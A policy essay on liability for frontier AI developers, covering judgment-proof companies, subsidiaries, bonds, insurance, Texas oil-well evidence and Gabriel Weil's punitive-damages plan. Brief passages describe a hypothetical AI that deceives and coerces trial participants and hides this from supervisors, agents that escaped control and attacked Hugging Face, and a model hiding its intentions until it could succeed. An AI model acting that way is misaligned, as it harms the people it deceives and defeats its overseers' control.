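Suppose a $5 million round of tests cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average the tests save society $10 million, twice what they cost. A developer with $2 billion in assets that always has to pay for its accidents saves the same $10 million, so it runs the tests. A developer with $100 million in assets can lose only that much, so the tests save it an average of $1 million and it skips them. The tests save a company more than they cost only if it has more than $500 million in assets.

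*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a lack of assets distorts both how carefully people do something dangerous and whether they do it at all. The developer with $100 million expects to pay $2 million in damages if it releases its model untested, although the expected harm is $20 million, so it will release a model that earns only $3 million. Higher damages don't help, because the developer would already lose everything it has if the harm occurred.

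A negligence rule reduces the problem, because running the required tests then removes the developer's whole 2 percent chance of ruin instead of half of it. Testing becomes worthwhile for a developer with $250 million in assets. A fine for skipping the tests can motivate even poorer companies. If a developer that skips them has a 10 percent chance of paying the fine, a fine just above $50 million is enough, and the developer with $100 million can afford that.

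A company's ability to pay a claim depends on its assets when the claim arrives, which can be far smaller than the money it has raised. A lab that raises $600 million and spends $550 million renting computers has $50 million left, plus a model that may be worth very little after a serious accident.

In theory, a company in this position may instead take too much care, as the economist Randolph Beard argued in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). If an accident would take everything the company has, some of its testing money would otherwise have gone to victims, so a dollar of testing costs its owners less than a dollar. Suppose a company with $950 million can cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 percent to 9 percent. That reduction is worth $10 million to society, but the company would pay up to $10.4 million for it.

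The exception hardly matters for rare accidents. When tests cut the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, only a company with between $990 million and $1 billion would pay more for the tests than they are worth to society. The developer with $100 million would pay $1.01 million for them instead of $1 million.

van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, also object that sensible shareholders would not leave spare money in such a company. They would pay it out as dividends before an accident could take it, and a dollar spent on tests would then cost them a full dollar. This objection is weaker for AI start-ups, which need their cash for computing and seldom pay dividends. Beard's result can also hold when a company buys its tests on credit, on terms that don't depend on how careful it is, since it never repays the loan after a ruinous accident.

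### Evidence that hazardous work moves to small companies

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for signs that large American companies had handed dangerous work to small ones between 1967 and 1980. Over those years, companies became more likely to have to compensate workers who fell ill after exposure to dangerous substances. Such diseases often appear long after the exposure, which gives a company many chances to avoid paying. Ringleb and Wiggins ranked industries by how often their workers were exposed to known or suspected carcinogens, and found that small companies entered the more hazardous industries at a markedly higher rate after liability increased.

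The evidence is indirect because it is a count of new small companies, not a record of large ones handing over their dangerous work. Van ’t Veld and colleagues offer another explanation for the new companies. A small company can escape large damages through bankruptcy, so higher liability gives it a cost advantage over large rivals. New small companies would then enter even if no large company had handed over any work.

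Shipping companies reacted more visibly to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Some prepared to divide their fleets into companies that each owned one ship. A Texas trader offered to take ownership of refiners' oil, and liability for it, during the voyage for at least ten cents a barrel. van 't Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. But the act came near the end of that period, so much of the increase may have had other causes.

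Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995. The number of states imposing strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than expected from their mix of industries. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small plants seemed to account for a larger share of the spills in those states. For industrial solvents, the difference disappeared after Alberini and Austin accounted for the mix of industries.

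These results don't show that large companies had moved their dangerous work. The share of plants with fewer than 20 employees rose only from 67 to 70 percent over the period, and it was about the same in states with and without strict liability. The data also covered plants rather than companies, so a small plant in the data could belong to a rich company.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) reversed the same two economists' earlier finding that strict liability came with more spills. States with serious spill problems may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the law look harmful even if it worked. When the economists modelled the states' choice of law, they found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of spills. They still thought small companies might have specialised in riskier processes, though the number of small companies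 had not necessarily grown.

The strongest evidence concerns subsidiaries. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent company has to pay for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site only if it ran the site itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies. Merely controlling the subsidiary does not make the parent liable. The decision gave parent companies new protection in the parts of the country where federal courts had applied broader rules, and changed little elsewhere.

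Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than comparable plants elsewhere. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer process changes aimed at reducing pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants probably polluted more because they took less care. The effect was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, as the theory predicts.

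The companies reported their own emissions, and nearly 85 percent of the observations showed no ground pollution, so the average depends on a minority of plants. Akey and Appel also studied subsidiaries that already existed. Their results show that protecting a parent company from liability weakens its incentive to pay for safety, but not that parent companies create subsidiaries to get that protection.

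A later article in the *Strategic Management Journal* found that each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The extra layers may not cause the emissions, since groups with dirtier businesses may need more complicated structures.

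### When contracting out costs more than it saves

Handing dangerous work to a company with few assets can also backfire. A contractor with little to lose takes less care and has more accidents, and the company that hired it may still have to pay for some of them. Brooks (2002) found in *Liability and organizational choice* that oil companies contracted out less of their transport after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability.

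Suppose a rich developer can do a dangerous job itself at an expected cost of $15 million, with $5 million going to tests and $10 million to damages. It could instead hire the contractor with $100 million, which would skip the tests and include in its price the $2 million it expects to pay in damages. The other $18 million of expected harm would fall on the victims unless a court made the rich developer pay. If the developer can't check the contractor's tests, hiring the contractor is cheaper only when the chance of such a ruling is below 72 percent.

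Brooks's finding and the rise in single-ship companies could both be true, because an oil company can stop hiring outside carriers and still put each of its own tankers in a separate company. Counting contractors would then miss the use of separate companies, which is the change that matters to victims.

### How an AI company could put dangerous work out of reach

An AI company could put its most dangerous training or testing in a subsidiary that owns very little. The California and New York penalties are hard to escape this way, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, or companies under common control. But this rule only determines whether the penalties apply, so victims of the subsidiary's accidents who sue the parent for damages still face the ordinary limits on a parent's liability.

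If courts decide that Article 101 of the EU AI Act refers only to the provider's own turnover, a subsidiary without sales would face a maximum fine of €15 million, however rich its parent. EU competition law is stricter, because the European Commission presumes that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns and can fine the two together.

A developer that hired a contractor to run dangerous experiments would still have duties under SB 53, because the company that trained the model has to follow its own safety framework. A court could also find the developer negligent for choosing or supervising the contractor badly. But the contractor might still bear most of the liability for an accident like the July break-in.

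A separately funded start-up is probably harder for the law to deal with. A large company can finance a lab, take a minority stake and buy access to its models. If the company doesn't control the lab, the lab is not an affiliate and the company's revenue doesn't count. The proposed FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap because its threshold is based on research spending. Even then, the lab might have too little money left to pay victims.

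When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can use the model in risky ways, and few of those people could pay for a serious accident. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover its rules on systemic risk, so the developer still has a duty to test. But once other people have modified the model and removed its safeguards, a victim will find it harder to prove that the original developer caused the harm.

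Moving abroad does not exempt a company from the EU's rules, which apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market. But it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no property in Europe. A regulator can instead threaten to block the company's products, which works well against a paid service but poorly against a model that people can download.

All five routes have ordinary commercial uses. Large companies invest in start-ups for access to good researchers, and developers publish weights to attract users, so a new subsidiary or partnership is not by itself evidence of avoidance.

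There seems to be no documented case of an AI company using any of these routes to avoid penalties or damages. This is not very reassuring, since the penalties are new and companies seldom write down such a motive. Civil penalties alone would hardly justify the trouble, because restructuring a large lab could easily cost more in legal fees than the $1 million maximum for a violation in California. Damages for a serious accident would be a much stronger reason to use these routes. California has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which at least gives it two sets of assets to claim against.

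To detect avoidance, researchers would need to know which company trained, tested and released each frontier model, who financed that company, and what assets and insurance it had. They could then check whether dangerous work moved to poorer companies soon after a new penalty took effect, and whether harmless work moved just as often. Contracts specifying who pays after an accident would be even more useful, but companies rarely publish them. New York's ownership statements will help a little from 2027, although only large developers have to file them.

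### Making parents, investors and lenders pay

Lawmakers can extend liability to someone richer than the company that caused the harm. Shavell explains that this reduces risk if the richer party has its own assets at stake and can control the company's behaviour. A parent company with $10 billion meets both conditions. If it had to pay whatever its subsidiary couldn't, it would insist on the $5 million of tests, because they would save the two companies a combined $10 million.

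Basing a parent company's liability on its involvement in a subsidiary's work could discourage supervision. After *Bestfoods*, a parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set general policies without becoming liable for its pollution, but it may be liable if its own employees run the site. Under a similar rule for AI, a parent that sent its best safety staff to run a subsidiary's tests could face more liability than one that stayed away. Making parents liable for every company they control would avoid this.

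Lenders are a harder case. In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995), the economist Rohan Pitchford warned that making lenders pay for a borrower's accidents can lead to more accidents. Suppose a lender becomes liable for the $900 million that the developer with $100 million can't pay. If the developer skips its tests, the lender expects to lose $18 million. The lender can recover this only by charging higher interest, which the developer can pay only if there is no accident, because an accident would leave it with nothing.

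The higher interest reduces what the developer's owners stand to lose from about $100 million to $82 million, so the tests are worth only $0.8 million to them instead of $1 million. But if the lender can judge the tests, it can offer a developer that runs them a discount worth about $9 million, which is more than the tests cost.

Liability makes most sense for investors with a seat on the board and access to test results. A bank that financed a data centre probably couldn't tell a good test for biological weapons risks from a bad one. Holding every small shareholder liable would make it much harder for new labs to raise money and would do little for safety, because small shareholders can't supervise the labs.

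### Minimum assets, bonds and insurance

A government could instead require every frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. In the example, a minimum just above $500 million would make every developer test. Shavell objects that such a rule also excludes companies that would willingly pay for the harm they are likely to do. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage but have an expected loss of only $100,000. Its owner may be able to pay that but not show that it has $2 million. If the regulator checks only once, a lab can also get around the minimum by spending the money on computing the next month.

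A bond secures the money before work starts. The company deposits a sum, or pays an insurer to guarantee it, and loses the deposit if it causes harm or fails to clean up. The US government has required bonds from natural gas producers on public land since the 1920s, according to the Hamilton Project (2023), partly because many are too small for the threat of damages to deter them. But a large cash bond is expensive. If investors want 15 percent a year and a $600 million deposit earns 4 percent, the bond costs $66 million a year, 13 times the cost of the tests.

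Insurance is cheaper because one insurer can cover many companies that are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. Companies without enough assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. The developer with $100 million would pay at least $20 million to fully insure the untested model, and $18 million of that would cover harm it could otherwise leave to the victims.

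The effect of compulsory insurance on testing depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer charges $20 million without the tests and $10 million with them, the developer runs them. If the insurer can't tell whether a developer has run the tests and charges everyone the same, a fully insured developer gains nothing by testing. Compulsory insurance could then reduce testing, because a company with $600 million and no insurance would have run the tests to protect its own money.

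The table compares these rules for the developer with $100 million. The tests cost $5 million.

| Rule | What the tests save | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1 million | Skips |
| Rich parent pays the rest | $10 million, shared with the parent | Tests |
| Lender pays the rest but can't judge the tests | $0.8 million | Skips |
| Lender pays the rest and can judge the tests | About $10 million | Tests |
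| Cash bond of $600 million | At least $6 million | Tests, if investors provide the bond |
| Full insurance, cheaper for developers that test | $10 million | Tests |
| Full insurance at one price for everyone | Nothing | Skips |

An insurer that can't judge a company's safety tests could limit its coverage to harm that exceeds what the company owns. The company with $600 million would then lose all of it in an accident, so it would keep testing, and the insurance would pay victims the other $400 million. This wouldn't make the developer with $100 million test, but that developer would have to pay a premium for most of the danger it creates, so it might decide not to release the model.

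### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on these remedies comes from Texas, where thousands of small companies produce oil and gas. About four-fifths of them had revenue below roughly $1 million a year in the late 1990s. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so it doesn't leak. Some owners went out of business instead and left "orphan" wells for the state to plug.

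In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond, replacing a partial requirement from 1991. Insurers priced the bonds according to each producer's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record (*Risky business*, American Economic Association, 2019). Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned each producer's renewal month, so producers couldn't choose when the rule applied to them.

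*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared producers before and after they came under the rule. The chance that a producer left the industry in a given year rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 10 percent. The table uses results by company size from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Its last two columns cover only producers that left the industry. A lease is the right to produce on a particular piece of land.

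| Size of producer | Yearly exit rate without the rule | Exit rate with the rule | Orphan wells per 100 leases, before | Orphan wells per 100 leases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% | 30.6% | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Second fifth | 15.8% | 26.7% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Third fifth | 9.0% | 14.4% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% | 8.9% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% | 5.7% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

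The changes for the two largest groups are too small to distinguish from chance. Statewide, new orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

Smaller producers that stayed in business cut their output by about 5 percent. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6 percent of leases went to a new operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9 percent in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks its harm may have exceeded its value. The rule therefore reversed the movement of hazardous work towards companies that couldn't pay for accidents.

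Breaches of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent. According to the American Economic Association, the improvement came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. This makes it more likely that the bonds caused the drop, because a general improvement in technology or enforcement should have affected large drillers too.

Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This figure is less certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies and used monthly totals for the whole state instead. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana put the fall at 51 percent, with a range of uncertainty from about 5 to 97 percent. The estimates for exits and orphan wells held up better in the same comparison.

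The rule has not solved the problem permanently. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier. A campaigner quoted there blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that across the United States, low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and wells that changed hands were less likely to be plugged.

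One reason is that the bonds are too small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* puts them at about $2,500 a well for some producers, while plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000. Weber (2021), in *Bonding Requirements for Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania*, recommends that Pennsylvania update its bond amounts every two years as costs change. It should also stop capping the total and stop letting one bond cover all of a company's wells.

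### Applying the Texas rule to AI

Bonds worked in Texas partly because insurers could judge the risk by comparing thousands of producers, each with a record of past violations. An insurer of frontier AI would have very few customers and no history of billion-dollar accidents to base premiums on. It could hire outside evaluators to repeat a developer's tests, but until it knows which tests prevent accidents, it may lower premiums merely for good paperwork. Until then, insurance that covers only the harm above a developer's own assets is safer. For the largest harms, private insurers may refuse to sell enough cover at any price.

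The Texas experience also supports basing the requirement on the model's danger rather than the company's revenue. Small producers caused a disproportionate share of the damage, so exempting them would have removed most of the benefit.

The insurance or bond requirement should apply before a developer starts training a frontier model, since accidents can happen during testing. It should also apply to any company that later buys the model, so that a developer can't sell a dangerous model to a buyer without cover. When a developer publishes the weights, a regulator has no single buyer to demand a bond from. The developer would have to arrange long-term cover before the release, and if no insurer would sell it, that would be a good reason to run more tests first.

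## Penalising risks of harm too large for any company to pay for

Compulsory insurance can pay for harm that exceeds a developer's assets, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, puts the current limit at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10 billion corresponds to about 1,000 deaths, while a pandemic started with a model's help could kill millions.

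### Why even a very rich lab would skip a worthwhile test

Suppose a $200 million test halves a 0.1 percent chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. On average, the test prevents $10 billion of harm, 50 times what it costs. A company with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the test saves it $250 million on average, and it runs the test. A company with $300 billion would save only $150 million, so it skips the test, as would any company with less than $400 billion.

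Anthropic's owners have roughly $1.7 trillion at stake, so they would gain from a test like this one if it cost up to $850 million. They would not gain if it cost $1 billion, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost. Victims would also collect far less than $1.7 trillion, because the shares would be worth very little after such a disaster.

Weil points out that a catastrophe might leave no functioning courts, or no survivors to sue, so nobody could collect damages. Also, in almost every US state, damages for a death cover what the survivors lose, but not the value of the life to the person who died. Read literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doesn't expect a court to apply it that literally, but would like legislators to change it.

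A developer's owners would die in a disaster that killed everyone, which gives them some reason to be careful, but one of Weil's examples shows that this isn't enough. In it, a company has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion, from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the expected harm to eight billion people is $80 billion. Releasing the model is probably in the company's interest even though the expected harm exceeds the expected gain.

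### When to rely on damages and when on safety rules

Making a company pay damages after an accident and setting safety rules beforehand are two ways to control the same risk. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

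A developer knows its own model better than a government does, which mostly favours liability over regulation. But nobody has experience of AI catastrophes, and a regulator that sees every lab's test results may understand some dangers better than any single lab. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically that if companies underestimate a danger the regulator understands, liability alone produces even less care than it usually does, and a safety rule can correct the mistake.

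When a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, there is a strong case for regulation. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that liability works well only if a company's assets are worth nearly as much as that harm. A safety rule, or a tax based on expected harm, doesn't require the company to have that much.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the type of disaster. Hugging Face was able to report July's attack to OpenAI because agents that break into a computer network tend to leave traces. Someone who gets help with a virus from a downloaded model may not leave any. Regulation therefore has a larger advantage over lawsuits when people misuse models than when models act on their own.

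Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while a regulator costs money every year. Lawsuits are expensive when they do happen. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs at least a dollar for each dollar a victim receives. For frontier AI, regulation is cheap relative to the danger, because there are few companies to supervise. The 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for the EU's supervision of general-purpose models would cost €32 million a year, assuming €200,000 each. Preventing even 1 percent of the $10 billion of expected harm in the example would justify that cost.

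So only the developer's better knowledge clearly favours liability for catastrophic risks. That advantage could still matter a great deal, since a regulator can't require a precaution it doesn't know about.

### Using both

A government can also combine liability with some required testing. In Shavell's model, this can work better than either method alone because the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company's activity is and has to set one standard for all of them. Liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower and spare the safer companies unnecessary work.

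Suppose two models look the same to a regulator, but one could cause a $10 billion accident and the other a $50 billion accident. Basic tests cost $30 million and cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Thorough tests cost $70 million and cut it to 0.3 percent. Each model's developer could pay for the accident, but has only a 50 percent chance of being sued successfully. The table shows the cost of testing plus the expected harm, in millions of dollars.

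| Rules | Less dangerous model | More dangerous model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No tests, 100 | Thorough tests, 220 | 320 |
| Thorough tests required, no liability | Thorough tests, 100 | Thorough tests, 220 | 320 |
| Basic tests required, plus liability | Basic tests, 80 | Thorough tests, 220 | 300 |
| Basic tests required, plus liability, but each developer has only $10 billion | Basic tests, 80 | Basic tests, 280 | 360 |

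Combining liability with a minimum safety standard is best as long as the developers have enough money to pay damages. In the last row, the developer of the more dangerous model no longer fears the full damages, so it does only the tests the standard requires. The regulator would then do better to require thorough tests from both developers. Shavell proved that, in general, once a company's assets or its chance of being sued are low enough, adding liability has no effect and safety depends entirely on the standard.

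Frontier labs are in nearly that position when it comes to the very largest disasters. A regulator shouldn't accept weaker tests for biological weapons risks just because developers can also be sued. For smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company, liability can still give developers a reason to test more than the rules require.

Another reason to use both methods is that a developer may not know how much care a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that negligence liability alone works badly under such uncertainty and that safety rules can correct it. A developer that hopes a court will accept one week of testing may run only a week, but a legal minimum of four weeks would prevent this. They also concluded that the minimum should be lower than if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998),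 in a comment with the same title, found that the proof needed one further, mild assumption.

A third reason is that money can't fully compensate for deaths. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when compensation is only partial, relying on negligence alone is inefficient, and combining liability with regulation may be best. The analysis concerns dangers that potential victims can partly avoid, so it applies better to chatbot users than to pandemic victims.

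### Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes relying mainly on liability, even for catastrophes. Developers would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their models cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. After an accident of that size, the developer can still pay, and courts will still exist to order the payment.

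The plan begins with strict liability. If a neighbour's pet tiger injures someone, the neighbour has to pay however careful they were, because the law treats keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make frontier models reliably safe.

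Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only if insured for that amount. The main purpose is to give a cautious outsider a say, since even an executive who dismisses the danger would have to persuade an insurer to cover the model.

Insurance alone can't deal with the largest risks. An insurer that covers $10 billion would save an average of only $5 million if the developer ran the $200 million test, so it would offer a very small discount for running it. Weil therefore adds punitive damages, which would make smaller accidents much more expensive. But Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. Where it does, the insurer would have no financial stake in those damages, which are the most important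 part of the plan.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each victim would receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the victim's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
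- CP is the victim's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of a disaster. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the disaster risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the disaster risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

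Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That amount is awarded as punitive damages and divided among the victims in proportion to their ordinary damages, so each receives $20 million.

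The last part of the formula matters when the injuries differ. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the victims (EP = 1), and the other 50 received a wrong dose because of a simple data error (EP = 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived victim would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but most of it goes to victims of the fault that could have led to a disaster.

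In this example, the developer pays $2 billion only if the accident happens. If the chance of the accident was 10 percent, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The formula can correct this if CT is the amount expected in advance, $1 million (10 percent of $10 million). Each victim would then receive $200 million, and the developer would pay $20 billion. But Weil also says courts could calculate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the damages too low whenever the accident was unlikely.

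Even uncorrected damages could have a large effect. In the catastrophe example, N is $20 billion without the $200 million test and $10 billion with it. If the company with $300 billion expects a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident first, the test saves it an extra $1 billion in punitive damages on average. Even a 1 percent chance would justify the cost of the test, which would save an average of $100 million in punitive damages and $150 million in ordinary ones.

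A victim with a $100,000 injury would get a huge windfall under this plan. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund instead, which would cost the developer just as much.

### Whether courts could award such damages

American law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The victims in Weil's example would receive punitive damages of 200 times their ordinary damages. At nine times, they would share $90 million, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion risk.

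The Court has sometimes been more flexible. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) stopped juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk in an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

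Weil replies that legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that a clear statute would warn companies in advance, which might address some of the constitutional concerns. He thinks courts are unlikely to make this change themselves, and admits that legislators who reform liability law almost always reduce liability. A legislature could perhaps avoid the limit on punitive damages by making developers pay the state a civil penalty instead, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

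Juries would have to estimate the tiny probability of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil suggests basing the estimate on safety tests. For each route by which a model could cause a disaster, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances are 20 percent and 0.5 percent, and the disaster would cost $2 trillion, this route adds $2 billion to N. The total would be a minimum, because the testers may have missed other routes.

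Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely a catastrophe is. If the catastrophe would cause $20 trillion of harm, a one-in-a-million chance gives damages of $20 million, while a one-in-a-thousand chance gives $20 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that courts' estimates would be so erratic that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

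Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and have to do it earlier, whereas a jury will have seen how the model failed. He says individual juries can be wrong as long as their errors average out. This is a good reply for small awards, but it works less well for very large ones. Suppose juries are equally likely to award nothing or $40 billion, so the average is the correct $20 billion. A developer with $15 billion can pay only $15 billion of the larger award, so it expects to pay $7.5 billion. The high awards therefore can't fully restore the incentive that the low ones remove.

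### Whether a smaller accident would come first

The plan has no effect on a disaster that developers expect to happen without warning. Weil accepts this as a serious limit, including in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024). But he points out that the plan can work even if smaller accidents are rare, as long as developers expect that a dangerous model would probably cause one before it caused a catastrophe.

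Events in 2026 partly support that expectation. OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents during testing, and their attack on Hugging Face is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. Under his plan, Hugging Face could have claimed damages for its own losses and for the risk of much greater harm. But these incidents are little evidence of whether there would be a similar warning before a model helped someone make a weapon. A highly capable model might also hide its intentions until it could succeed.

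Developers might respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer of the clinical trial system halves the number of victims but leaves the disaster risk unchanged, each of the remaining 50 receives $40 million. The total is still $2 billion, and the developer can lower it only by reducing N.

A developer pays nothing, however, if it prevents every small accident. It could do that by making its model behave well in ordinary use, where people would notice a problem, without finding out what the model would do with more power. Weil acknowledges that the plan could fail this way, but sees no strong reason to think it likely. Developers would also have a powerful reason to hide accidents. A developer that kept a near miss out of court by quietly paying each of the 100 victims $1 million would save $1.9 billion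 in punitive damages. The plan therefore needs strict penalties for concealment.

### Tort law as a supplement to regulation

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, should play a smaller part. As Weil describes their article, they saw it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted tort law could handle very large harms, thought courts would adapt too slowly, and worried that some developers would irrationally ignore the threat of being sued. They also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation.

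Weil answers that legislators could set the liability rules in advance, without waiting for courts, and that insurers would restrain reckless developers. He argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, because officials know less than developers and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. Regulation is good at enforcing known precautions, but strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new ones.

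Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because of catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, if it chose the safer release, it might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and survive.

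Ramakrishnan's other example shows that this advantage is limited. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can spend $10 million to cut the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 percent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 percent. Spending $200 million is best for society. Under strict liability the developer spends $10 million, because spending another $40 million would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. Under a negligence rule it spends $50 million if courts treat that as reasonable care.

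The figures don't support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the $200 million option. If courts required that option, the developer would do better to spend $10 million, be negligent, and accept an expected loss of $50 million. Spending the $200 million would be worthwhile only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence covers. Weil says courts ask whether a company was careful enough in what it did, but not whether it should have done it at all, so a developer could avoid liability for a danger that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He found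 no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that no version of liability is enough. Besides discouraging companies from looking for dangers, a large lawsuit can make a developer more reckless. If a company with $100 billion faces a likely judgment of $150 billion, its owners will be left with nothing unless it makes more than $50 billion before paying. They may rush out a risky model because they have nothing more to lose if it causes a second disaster.

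In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that regulating AI through tort law was better than imposing detailed safety rules, because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. He now says they are emerging, and that independent experts or officials urgently need the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

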